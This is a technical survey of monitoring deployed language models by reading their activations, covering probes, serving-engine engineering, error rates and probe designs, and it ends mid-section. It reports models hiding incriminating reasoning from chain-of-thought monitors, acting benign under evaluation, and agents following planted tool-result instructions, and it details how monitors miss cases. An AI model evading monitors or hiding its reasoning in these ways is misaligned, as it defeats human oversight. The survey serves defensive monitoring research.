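# Activation extraction, feature analysis and circuit tracing for monitoring deployed language models

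## What is read inside a model and what a production monitor needs

A deployed language model is one that people are using. It may answer customers, write code, or work as an agent that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers monitor these models to detect users seeking help with something harmful and models doing things nobody asked them to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

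The typical monitor today is a second language model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is black-box monitoring, which uses only text and actions. White-box monitoring also reads the numbers the monitored model computes while producing its text.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each token's list separately. Each part adds its result to a running sum, called the residual stream, and the next part reads the new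 total. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The residual stream is the usual place to read activations, because every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide, which makes about 100,000 numbers per token and 100 million for a request of a thousand tokens. Nobody stores all of these for live traffic. Activation extraction means copying a few chosen activations out of the model while it runs and labelling each with its request and token. Such lists of raw numbers are "opaque to a human reader", as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural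 Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

### Probes, features and circuits

Suppose a user asks for a Python program that records keystrokes, hides itself from the list of running programs and emails the results to a stranger. The user adds that it is for a school project.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. Its developer collects examples with and without the property, extracts the model's activations on them, and fits a rule that separates the two groups. A probe for malicious software would return a single score for the keystroke request, perhaps 0.93.

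A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For the same request, the features might show that the concepts of Python, keyboard input, concealment and homework are active.

A circuit is a group of features, and the influences between them, that produced an output. Circuit tracing estimates those influences for one output and draws them as a diagram called an attribution graph. If the model refused the request, a circuit could indicate whether the refusal depended on the concealment or only on the word "keystrokes".

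In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches. One starts from a human concept and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it, as a probe does. The other takes the network apart first and then tries to work out what each piece does, as in feature analysis and circuit tracing. A probe will therefore miss any danger that nobody thought to train it on. A dictionary of features may include that danger, but somebody has to interpret the entry correctly. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes detect correlations. For example, if all the harmful examples used to train a malware probe contained code and none of the harmless ones did, the probe might detect code rather than malware.

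Probing is the oldest of these methods. It began in 2016 as a way to find out what information each layer of a trained network holds, and researchers later turned it into a safety monitor, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes.

### Monitoring, auditing and investigation

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes three stages at which people read a model's internals: when auditing the model before deployment, when monitoring it during operation, and when investigating incidents afterwards.

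Auditors, investigators and monitors work under very different conditions. An auditor chooses the test cases and can spend days on a few of them. An investigator starts from an output already known to be bad and looks for its cause. A monitor has to handle every request at the speed of the service, without knowing which ones are bad. A slow method that needs an expert to read its results can be excellent for auditing and investigation but useless for monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a tool for turning activations into sentences helped them audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. This is evidence about the tool's value for auditing, but it is little evidence about whether the tool could screen live traffic.

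Even a very good audit probably would not make monitoring unnecessary. The audit of Claude found internal signs that the model was treating a situation as a test when its text did not mention one. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, points out that a model capable of deception and aware that it is being evaluated may appear benign in the test and behave differently once deployed. Users also bring requests that no auditor thought of.

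### Why reading the text may not be enough

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Taylor (2026), summarising *Loss of Oversight*, ranks this text as the most informative signal now available to a monitor and treats monitoring actions alone as a minimum, adequate where an action is obviously harmful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed those with access only to actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Anyone who proposes reading activations therefore has to explain what they add to the chain of thought.

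A model can reason without writing its reasoning down. Each token passes through every layer whether or not the model writes any working, and a capable model can do a good deal in those passes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in December 2026 AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

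A second estimate agrees but is much less certain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an analysis from September 2026, made Astra answer 37 sets of tasks immediately and estimated the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeded half the time. The result was probably 15 to 40 minutes, against about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. However, Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the sets, so the data barely constrained the fitted curve. The analysts added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This assumption lowered the point estimate for the short-answer tasks from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. Among the sets that gave a usable estimate on their own, the median was only 2 to 3 minutes, but this excludes the sets on which Astra did best. The size of the increase is uncertain, but there is little doubt that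 Astra does more unwritten work than GPT-5.5, since it scored at least as well on 33 of the 37 sets.

A model can also be selective about what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do but not how often it does so.

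*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a short argument that activations contain no information beyond what is in the text, and none of the above proves otherwise. Let O be everything the model has read and written so far, A the activation, and Y what the monitor is meant to detect, such as whether the model is about to do harm. The model computes A from O by a fixed procedure, so anyone who has O, knows the procedure and has unlimited computing power can work out A. Being given A would therefore tell them nothing new about Y. In the notation of information theory, I(Y; A | O) = 0.

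The argument is correct, and it rules out some of the more fanciful claims about what can be read inside a model. But it does little to weaken the practical case for reading activations, because no real monitor has unlimited computing power. If a model has done the equivalent of 40 minutes of mathematics without writing it down, a monitor that sees only the text must redo the mathematics to get the result. A probe can read the result from the model's activations, though whether a given probe does so has to be tested.

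### Error rates, thresholds and rare events

Most monitors produce a score and flag a case when its score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

Researchers often prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

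AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the harmful case and S⁻ that of the harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

As Gao puts it, an operator "does not deploy an AUROC". Gao studied an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B that had just read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction. One version reached an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent misbehaved. This can happen because AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while a strict threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. If those few outscore the harmful ones, the monitor catches nothing. The test was small and used a single model, so, as Gao acknowledges, it does not show that activation monitors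 generally fail. On a set of high-stakes requests, a monitor combining activations with text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% at its 5% setting, which makes it usable but much less impressive than its AUROC alone would lead readers to expect.

Rare events make matters worse. Take a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is right. In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, the monitor catches a share c of those, and its false positive rate is f, then the share of flags that are right is cp / (cp + f(1 − p)). With p at one in ten thousand, nearly everything depends on f:

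| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

The table flatters the monitor, since a real one would catch fewer harmful requests as its threshold rose.

A cascade can reduce false alarms. A monitor that uses little compute screens every request and passes the ones it flags to a monitor that uses more. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps 81 of the 90 harmful requests and about 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones, so 45% of the remaining flags are correct. If it instead wrongly flags the same harmless requests as the first, it removes none of them. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, found that the errors of probes were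 uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, which is encouraging for cascades that combine the two.

A monitor may check an agent's task many times, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check of a harmless task has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao calculates that, when p is 5%, this chance is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per check or per task.

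### Five requirements for production

There is no settled standard for monitoring deployed AI. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as nascent. But an operator deciding whether to switch a monitor on would want it to meet at least five requirements.

1. Affordable speed and cost. Probes start with an advantage here, because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes. How fast a monitor must be depends on its place in the system. An inline monitor checks before the next token goes out, so any delay reaches the user, while an asynchronous one runs alongside and may raise its alarm too late to stop the output. The surrounding software matters too: *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a system for running probes on live models, points out that common research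 tools have no notion of a serving request or a time limit.

2. Accuracy at a tolerable false positive rate. What is tolerable depends on the volume of traffic and the number of people available to review flags. Demonstrating a low rate also takes a lot of data. By Gao's formula, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5% rate with 95% confidence. For the 0.01% rate in the table above, the same formula gives about 30,000.

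3. Stability when the model or the traffic changes. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on new tasks, with the model and the monitor both unchanged. Developers also update their models, and a probe trained on the old activations may go stale.

4. An output someone can act on. Monitoring prevents harm, in AISI's account, by triggering automated safeguards or human review. A score is enough to block a request automatically. A human reviewer also wants to know what set off the alarm, and a list of features might help if its labels are right.

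5. Evidence from live use. Test sets contain far more harm than real traffic does, and their authors are not trying to get past the monitor. One cautious way to gather live evidence is shadow deployment, in which the operator runs the monitor on real requests and records its verdicts without acting on them. Reviewers can then check the flags and count the false alarms. Counting the misses is much harder, because they lie somewhere among the requests that nobody had a reason to look at.

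## Engineering measurements of activation extraction in serving systems

Scoring an activation takes little arithmetic. Getting the right activations out of a model that is answering many people at once is harder, and it causes most of the overhead and most of the mistakes.

Extracting activations in a research notebook takes a few lines of Python. The researcher loads a model with a library such as Hugging Face Transformers and attaches a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes and receives that layer's output. For a single 50-token prompt, the output is a table of 50 rows, one per token, in order.

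Companies that serve a model to the public instead use a serving engine, a program designed to generate as many tokens per second as possible on expensive graphics processors (GPUs). vLLM and SGLang are two leading open-source engines. Optimisations make them fast, but nearly every one breaks something that a notebook hook depends on.

### Matching rows to requests

A serving engine already has all of a prompt's tokens, so it can process them together, in a phase called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decoding. Under continuous batching, the engine combines prefill and decoding work from whichever requests are active at each step and runs it through the model in one pass. It also splits long prompts across several steps (chunked prefill) so that they do not delay other users' requests.

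Suppose request A is well into its answer, request B is partway through a ten-token prompt, and request C has just begun its answer. The engine schedules one token for A, four for B and one for C. Each layer then processes a single table of six rows, and nothing in the table identifies the requests. The correct labels, counting from zero, are these:

| Row | Request | Position in the request | Token |
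|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A (12-token prompt) | 20 | ninth token of the answer |
| 1 | B (10-token prompt) | 4 | fifth token of the prompt |
| 2 | B | 5 | sixth token of the prompt |
| 3 | B | 6 | seventh token of the prompt |
| 4 | B | 7 | eighth token of the prompt |
| 5 | C (6-token prompt) | 6 | first token of the answer |

The monitor must compute these labels from the engine's scheduler, which records the order of the requests and, for each request, the number of tokens scheduled and the number c already processed. Row ℓ of a request, counting from 0, is at position c + ℓ. For B, c is 4, so its four rows are positions 4 to 7. *Undercurrent* repeats this calculation at every step because the layout changes each time. If A finishes, B's last two prompt tokens take rows 0 and 1 of the next table and C moves to row 2. A probe trained on the last prompt token therefore has no input for B in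 the first table, and its input for B in the second is row 1.

Simple code gets this wrong without any visible error. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a vLLM hook that saves the last row of the table, which is correct when the engine holds a single request. In the example above, the hook would return C's activation, whichever user the operator wanted to check.

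In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such a mistake. Their software, LMSM, runs inside vLLM and applies an operator's rules to activations. When it stored each request's evidence under the request's own identifier, no evidence reached the wrong request in 37,488 runs. They then stored the evidence by row and stopped clearing it when a new request arrived. With the same probes and thresholds, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed, and the monitor released 878 responses to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, that it had previously refused. An offline test of the probes would not have detected the problem, because the probes were unchanged.

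Prefix caching causes a related problem. Many requests start with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, so engines store the results for that text and reuse them instead of computing them again. Skipped tokens produce no new activations. This once caused SGLang to return misaligned activations, and *Fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (Dutch-voyage, 2025) proposed a correction. Another user reported that, even with the patch, sending the same request repeatedly returned the activation of only one prompt token. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by reading activations only at the prompt's last token, which vLLM computes even when the rest comes from the cache. A probe that averages over the whole prompt needs activations from every token, so its operator would have to turn caching off or store the probe's partial results alongside the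 cache.

### Reading the right tensor

A hook can read the wrong numbers even when it selects the right row. In vLLM's Llama-family models, each layer postpones its last addition to the residual stream because the engine can do it faster when it is fused with the start of the next layer. The layer returns two tensors (tables of numbers): the output of its MLP part and the running sum before that output is added. The residual stream is the sum of the two, so a hook that takes only the first tensor gets the MLP output instead.

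Undercurrent adds the two tensors in a separate copy because vLLM later overwrites both. *VERS* (2026), a project that edits the activations of reasoning models, also works on the sum. The published hook that saves the last row takes only the first tensor when a layer returns several. Its example model is Llama-3.1-8B, and if vLLM behaved as Undercurrent describes when running that model, the hook was saving MLP outputs. These have the same width as the residual stream, so a probe would still run on them and return a score.

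Comparing two backends can catch code that reads the MLP output instead of the residual stream. Undercurrent's release test builds a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2 with random weights, runs each in both Hugging Face and vLLM on the same prompt, and compares the residual stream at the first and last layers token by token. The two backends must agree to within one part in a thousand, whereas reading the MLP output gives an error about as large as the signal. Version 0.1.0 passed the test on an NVIDIA L4, a data-centre GPU.

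The test checks the right thing, and any operator could repeat it on their own model. However, it covers two toy models at full numerical precision. Production models usually run at lower precision, where rounding can move a score near its threshold to the other side.

### Graphs, multiple GPUs and copies

A model's forward pass consists of many small GPU operations, and starting each one from Python takes time. Serving engines therefore record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it. Replay does not run any Python, so ordinary Python hooks don't fire. The easy solution is to turn CUDA graphs off and use eager execution, which Undercurrent's vLLM adapter requires. Its documentation marks the adapter as experimental.

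Python hooks slow serving substantially on a fast GPU. Zhang and colleagues found that monitoring through a Python hook cut vLLM's throughput on an NVIDIA H100 to between 35% and 49% of normal, while building the same monitoring policy into the computation graph kept it at 96% or more. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) found a similar gap on the older A100. Altering activations at a single layer increased the average time between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, both research libraries. The increase was 1.2% with OrigaMI, which compiles such operations into the graph.

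Large models have to be split across several GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes a partial result, and the GPUs then combine their results. A hook on every GPU may collect fragments if it fires before this step, or several identical copies if it fires afterwards. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on eight GPUs. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so it didn't have to reassemble fragments.

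*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a tool in which each GPU exports the activations it holds, tagged so that another program can join them later. With a 14-billion-parameter model on two and four GPUs, this added 1.7% to 3.3% overhead to offline runs.

The last obstacle is copying activations from the GPU to the host, meaning the machine's ordinary processor and memory. This is slow, and if the model waits for each copy, users wait too. DMI-Lib first copies activations to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is quick, and a separate process moves them to the host while the model keeps running. This works until the model produces activations faster than the connection can carry them. When Yu and colleagues captured tensors at all 325 available points during prompt processing, the run took about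 seven to eight times as long as normal. In one such test, dropping the activations of some requests reduced the added time from 692% to 56% of the normal run time.

A monitor can avoid most of this traffic by running the probe on the GPU and copying only its score to the host, as LMSM and OrigaMI do. Where the data go matters more than the size of the probe. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated 15 features on the host instead of the GPU, throughput fell to about a fifth of normal because the GPU had to stop for each value.

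### Waiting for a verdict

For inline probes, Undercurrent gives the approximate delay per step as

delay ≈ Σ m(t_c + t_p)

where the sum runs over the installed probes, m is the number of activations that a probe reads in that step, t_c is the time to copy one activation and t_p the time to score it. In vLLM everyone in the batch waits, including users whose requests have no probe attached. An asynchronous probe avoids this by taking its activations from a queue, at the price of a later verdict.

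Even with an inline verdict, vLLM generates at least one more token after the flagged one, and may generate several under heavy load, because it schedules a whole step before checking for cancelled requests. The delay can grow by another step if the engine runs in a separate process from Undercurrent's router.

One extra word of a harmful answer hardly matters, but an extra token from an agent could matter if it completes a command. LMSM avoids releasing extra tokens by holding the entire response at a gate between the model and the user until generation ends, so users no longer see the response appear word by word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a gate could instead hold each token only until the checks covering it have finished.

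Operators must also decide what happens to a request when a probe crashes or takes too long. A fail-open rule lets the request continue unchecked, even if it is harmful. A fail-closed rule stops the request, so a fault in the monitor interrupts the service. Undercurrent's documentation recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks.

It also has a circuit breaker that returns a probe with a time limit to the default mode after five consecutive failures. By the paper's definition, that mode waits for the probe to finish, so the breaker appears to remove the time limit and keep the slow probe. Operators should test this before relying on it.

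Some checks may be missed without a crash or a timeout, because an optimisation skips the hook or an answer ends before the probe is due to run. LMSM therefore records which checks were due and which took place for each request. In 416 requests where Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed the capture or an observation, the user received only a fixed refusal. The record distinguishes these requests from those with answers too short to reach a check scheduled for the 64th token, for which the operator sets a rule in advance.

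For asynchronous probes the equivalent problem is a full queue. Undercurrent can drop the oldest activation, drop the newest, or make generation wait. Its slow-probe test attached a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took per token, to a queue with room for four:

| When the queue is full | Median time to the last token | Activations scored, of 1,008 |
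|---|---|---|
| No probe attached | 2.96 s | – |
| Drop the oldest | 2.67 s | 479 |
| Drop the newest | 2.69 s | 503 |
| Make generation wait | 5.96 s | 1,008 |

The runs with dropping were slightly faster than the run without a probe, but the difference is probably noise. The probe missed half of the answer, so it could easily miss harm that only a few tokens reveal. Undercurrent counts the dropped activations, and an operator should treat that count as part of the monitor's error rate, because a request with half its activations missing has not been fully checked.

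### What the speed measurements cover

The November 2026 Undercurrent paper also timed faster probes. A simple probe that computes the length of the activation vector took about 24 microseconds per activation. A small neural network, which requires about as much computation as a trained classifier, took about 160 microseconds. Running eight of these networks inline added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model took. Total throughput with probes stayed within 7% of throughput without them and was sometimes higher. Throughput without probes itself varied by 5% between runs, so the paper claims no specific overhead.

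All of these timings come from GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, running on a laptop CPU. The paper states that it gives no overhead figures for GPUs. Its author, Alizishaan Khatri, works at Wrynx, the company that makes the tool.

The probes' overhead was a negligible 2.7% on the laptop, but it may not be negligible on a production GPU. Yu and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on an H100, and the probes' 1.28 milliseconds would be 18% of that. If 32 users were decoding at once and the host scored their activations one after another, the probes would need 41 milliseconds per step, nearly six times as long as the model. This is only a rough calculation, because a server's processor is faster than a laptop's and a better design would score the activations together.

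*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) also belongs with the systems above. It ran 1,000 monitors at once, each applying a short logical rule to a handful of features. Other groups have measured GPUs directly, and their results are much more useful for judging overhead.

| Measured by | Hardware | What ran alongside the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | one H100 | one policy using probes or selected features, on 4-billion-parameter models | at most 4% of throughput |
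| Blum and colleagues | two to eight A100s | nine applications, one at a time, on models of 8 to 123 billion parameters | 1.84% of throughput on average |
| Spanioli and David | one A100 | 1,000 small rule-based monitors, on a 9-billion-parameter model | 2% to 3% of throughput |
| Yu and colleagues | one H100 | export of the hidden states of every layer to the host | about 6% extra latency at moderate load |

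These groups used different models, workloads and baselines, so the table can't be used to rank their systems. Each group also measured its own software. Still, overhead was in single figures in four separate implementations, which is fairly good evidence that a few well-integrated probes are practical to run.

Averages can hide delays that some users notice. Spanioli and David also report the slowest 1% of decoding steps, at eight requests per second. Their rule-based monitors lengthened these steps by 5.5%, small neural-network probes by 24%, and probes built on full sparse autoencoders by 96%. The last two figures are for 1,000 monitors that read every layer and every token. Every type added little overhead when it read only one layer at the last token. Many of the monitors had random or synthetic weights, which is fine for measuring overhead but not accuracy.

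Computing features takes more time and memory than running probes because a sparse autoencoder is a large network. Blum and colleagues found that running one on a single layer increased the average time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and running them on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. A set of five also took up 11.5 gigabytes on each of four GPUs running a 70-billion-parameter model. This left less room for users' requests, so the engine could handle about 35 at a time instead of 50.

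LMSM saves compute by computing only the features its rules mention, 15 out of 163,840 in one case. This is sensible, but it loses one of the main attractions of a feature dictionary, the chance of noticing a danger that nobody had listed, and in that respect the 15 preselected features are much like 15 probes.

Nobody in this group timed a monitor on live traffic with a model of the largest size. LMSM will not start if the operator splits the model across GPUs or uses speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Goodfire processed 14,000 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model on eight GPUs, but it was collecting training data from text prepared in advance. Because it did not have to generate answers or serve waiting users, it could leave out support for CUDA graphs.

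### What the engines now offer

vLLM has had its own way of extracting activations since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it grew out of speculative decoding, where the small drafting model often takes the large model's activations as input. vLLM sets up a dummy drafting model that does no drafting and simply stores the activations it receives in the engine's ordinary cache memory. A connector then writes them to a file. Because the engine manages the activations like any other cached data, chunked prefill and prefix caching continue to work.

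When vLLM introduced activation extraction, it saved activations only for prompt tokens, and generation had to wait while they were written to disk. The current documentation lists an option to include output tokens, which is off by default. vLLM's stated purposes for the feature are training draft models, training smaller models to imitate larger ones, and offline analysis. An operator could also use it to collect training data for a probe, but the feature cannot act on the probe's scores.

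SGLang's *Model Hooks* describes how operators can use server settings to attach hooks to chosen parts of a model, then log activations or export them to other tools. A separate setting, also off by default, makes SGLang return activations with its responses. NNsight can work with vLLM and lets researchers read and edit almost anything inside a model. However, according to Undercurrent's comparison of tools, users must write a custom generation loop to stop a single request based on a probe's output.

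IBM's plug-in for vLLM has changed quickly enough to make older measurements misleading. Yu and colleagues tested an early version and found that users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 without the plug-in. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from November 2026 that builds activation capture into the CUDA graphs by default and works with vLLM's standard server. The paper reports a "small decoding overhead" but gives no figure. Its examples include a probe that scores an agent's next step for signs that the agent is about to follow an instruction planted in a tool result.

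### Storage, retention and privacy

An operator who can extract activations may be tempted to keep them all. Take a large model with a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide, 80 layers, and 2 bytes per number. One token then takes up

8,192 × 80 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes. A million tokens take up 1.3 terabytes. A single layer needs 16,384 bytes per token, or about 16 gigabytes per million tokens. A service that handles a billion tokens a day would produce 1.3 petabytes daily from all layers and 16 terabytes from one.

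Real collections are about this large. Goodfire's activations from one layer over 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Schmitt-Ulms reports 268 megabytes for a single 8,000-token request on a much smaller model, with only four layers saved. Training probes on long inputs also takes a lot of space, since by the same arithmetic one 100,000-token document fills 1.6 gigabytes at a single layer of the example model.

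Logging every layer of every request is impractical for most services, and logging even one layer is expensive. A million scores, at 4 bytes each, take only 4 megabytes. However, an operator who keeps only scores can't apply a better probe to past traffic, unless they have also kept the text and the exact version of the model. They can then recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences, which uses computing time instead of storage. A reasonable arrangement would be to keep scores for all requests, and activations from the monitored layer only for requests that the monitor flagged. If 1% of tokens belong to flagged requests, the stored activations take about 160 megabytes per million tokens processed.

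Activations also contain information about the people who wrote the prompts. A person cannot read the raw numbers, but the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built turns them into sentences, so activations should not be treated as anonymous. vLLM's example connector also saves each request's token identifiers with its activations, and anyone with the model's public vocabulary can turn those identifiers back into the user's exact prompt. The prompt can therefore still be recovered from the saved file after the chat log is deleted.

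Stored activations carry a risk that stored scores mostly do not. A score measures one property chosen in advance, but someone with the activations could later train a new probe for a user's health, politics or religion and run it on everything stored. Undercurrent's default outputs record only the shape and number format of each activation. Its documentation discourages covert surveillance and the inference of sensitive traits, and advises operators to disclose what they monitor and to keep the data only as long as they need it, but the software cannot enforce this advice. Operators should give activations at least the same access controls and deletion dates as the conversations they came from, and should delete both when a user asks for either to be deleted.

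## Controlled tests of probes that detect harmful requests

Activations copied from the right row and layer are useful only if a probe can use them to tell whether a request is harmful. Researchers test this on labelled prompts. Unlike with live traffic, they know which of these the probe should flag.

### From labelled prompts to a threshold

Training a probe leaves the monitored model unchanged. Each prompt has a label, ℓ = 1 if it is harmful and ℓ = 0 if it is harmless, and the probe turns all the activations X of the prompt at one layer into a single number, f(X). Adding a learned constant b and applying the function σ gives a probability:

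p = σ(f(X) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the probe's weights, and b, to make the average of this loss over all prompts as small as possible:

loss = −ℓ log p − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)

A harmful prompt adds about 0.1 to the total if the probe assigns it a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and about 2.3 if the probe assigns it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

Probes need little training data by the standards of machine learning. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, Google DeepMind trained probes on 3,175 prompts, using activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the random starting weights affect the resulting probe, DeepMind trained each design 100 times and kept the probe with the lowest error on a validation set.

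DeepMind also used the validation set to choose the threshold, picking the one with the lowest weighted average of several error rates. The weights were 5 for each rate of missed attacks, 2 for each rate of false alarms on harmless security questions, and 50 for the rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts. Suppose one threshold flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts and misses 20% of attacks, while a lower one flags 1% and misses 12%. Leaving out the security questions, the weighted sums are 50 × 0.1 + 5 × 20 = 105 and 50 × 1 + 5 × 12 = 110. DeepMind's method would choose the first threshold, even though it misses many more attacks.

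### Combining the scores of many tokens

A prompt has one activation per token, but the operator needs one score per prompt. Probe designs differ mainly in how they combine the activations into that score. In the formulas below, x_j is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens.

The mean linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned list of weights w and averages the results:

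f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

The exponential-moving-average (EMA) probe, which DeepMind credits to Anthropic, uses the same learned weights but keeps a running average that gradually forgets earlier tokens. Its score is the highest value the average reaches:

E_0 = 0,  E_j = α(w·x_j) + (1 − α)E_{j−1},  f = max_j E_j

With α = 0.5, the usual choice, each token counts half as much as the one after it.

The attention probe first passes every activation through a small neural network, giving y_j. It then takes a weighted average in which the weights depend on the activations themselves:

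f = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)(v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

Here h indexes the probe's heads, which are copies of the calculation with different learned parameters. In each head, v_h gives every token a score and q_h sets that score's weight in the average. To update the result as a prompt grows, the probe only has to store two numbers per head, the current average and the total weight so far.

MultiMax, one of DeepMind's own designs, drops the averaging and takes the highest-scoring token in each head:

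f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

The last design, the max of rolling means, is a compromise. It averages over a short window of w neighbouring tokens, slides the window along the prompt and keeps the highest average. For one head, with attention weights a_j = exp(q·y_j) and token scores v_j = v·y_j:

f = max_t [ Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j ], with both sums running from j = t − w + 1 to t

DeepMind used a window of ten tokens.

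An invented example with three prompts shows why this choice matters. The first prompt has six tokens with scores of −1, −1, 3, 4, 3 and −1, where the three positive scores belong to a harmful passage. The second has the same passage in the middle of 100 tokens, and the other 97 tokens all score −1. The third is a harmless 100-token prompt in which one odd word scores 1.5 and everything else scores −1. Each probe flags a prompt if the probe's result is above zero. The attention probe gives each token with a positive score e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the others, and the rolling mean uses a window of three equally weighted tokens.

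| Probe | Short harmful prompt | Long harmful prompt | Long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.17 | −0.87 | −0.98 |
| Attention | 2.82 | −0.19 | −0.83 |
| EMA | 2.78 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| MultiMax (one head) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Max of rolling means | 3.33 | 3.33 | −0.17 |

The mean falls from 7/6 to −87/100 because the 97 ordinary tokens outweigh the three harmful ones. The attention probe fails the same way on even longer prompts, since enough ordinary tokens will cancel out the harmful ones however much weight it gives them. Taking the maximum avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which have more chances to contain one misleading word. Only the rolling mean classifies all three prompts correctly here, and it too would fail if the harmful passage were much shorter than its window.

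### The Gemini 2.5 Flash experiments

DeepMind's test sets show the same pattern with real activations. They cover cyber misuse, which is hard to detect because requests for attacks resemble the everyday work of people who defend computers. All the test data differs in some way from the training and validation data. For example, the ordinary prompts in the test set are all about coding, while none in the validation set are.

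The long prompts differed most, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them ordinary program code. Half of the comparison tested whether the probe could find a harmful request somewhere in that code, and the other half tested whether it would avoid flagging a harmless one. Except where noted in the table, neither the probes' training data nor the validation set used to choose their thresholds contained such prompts.

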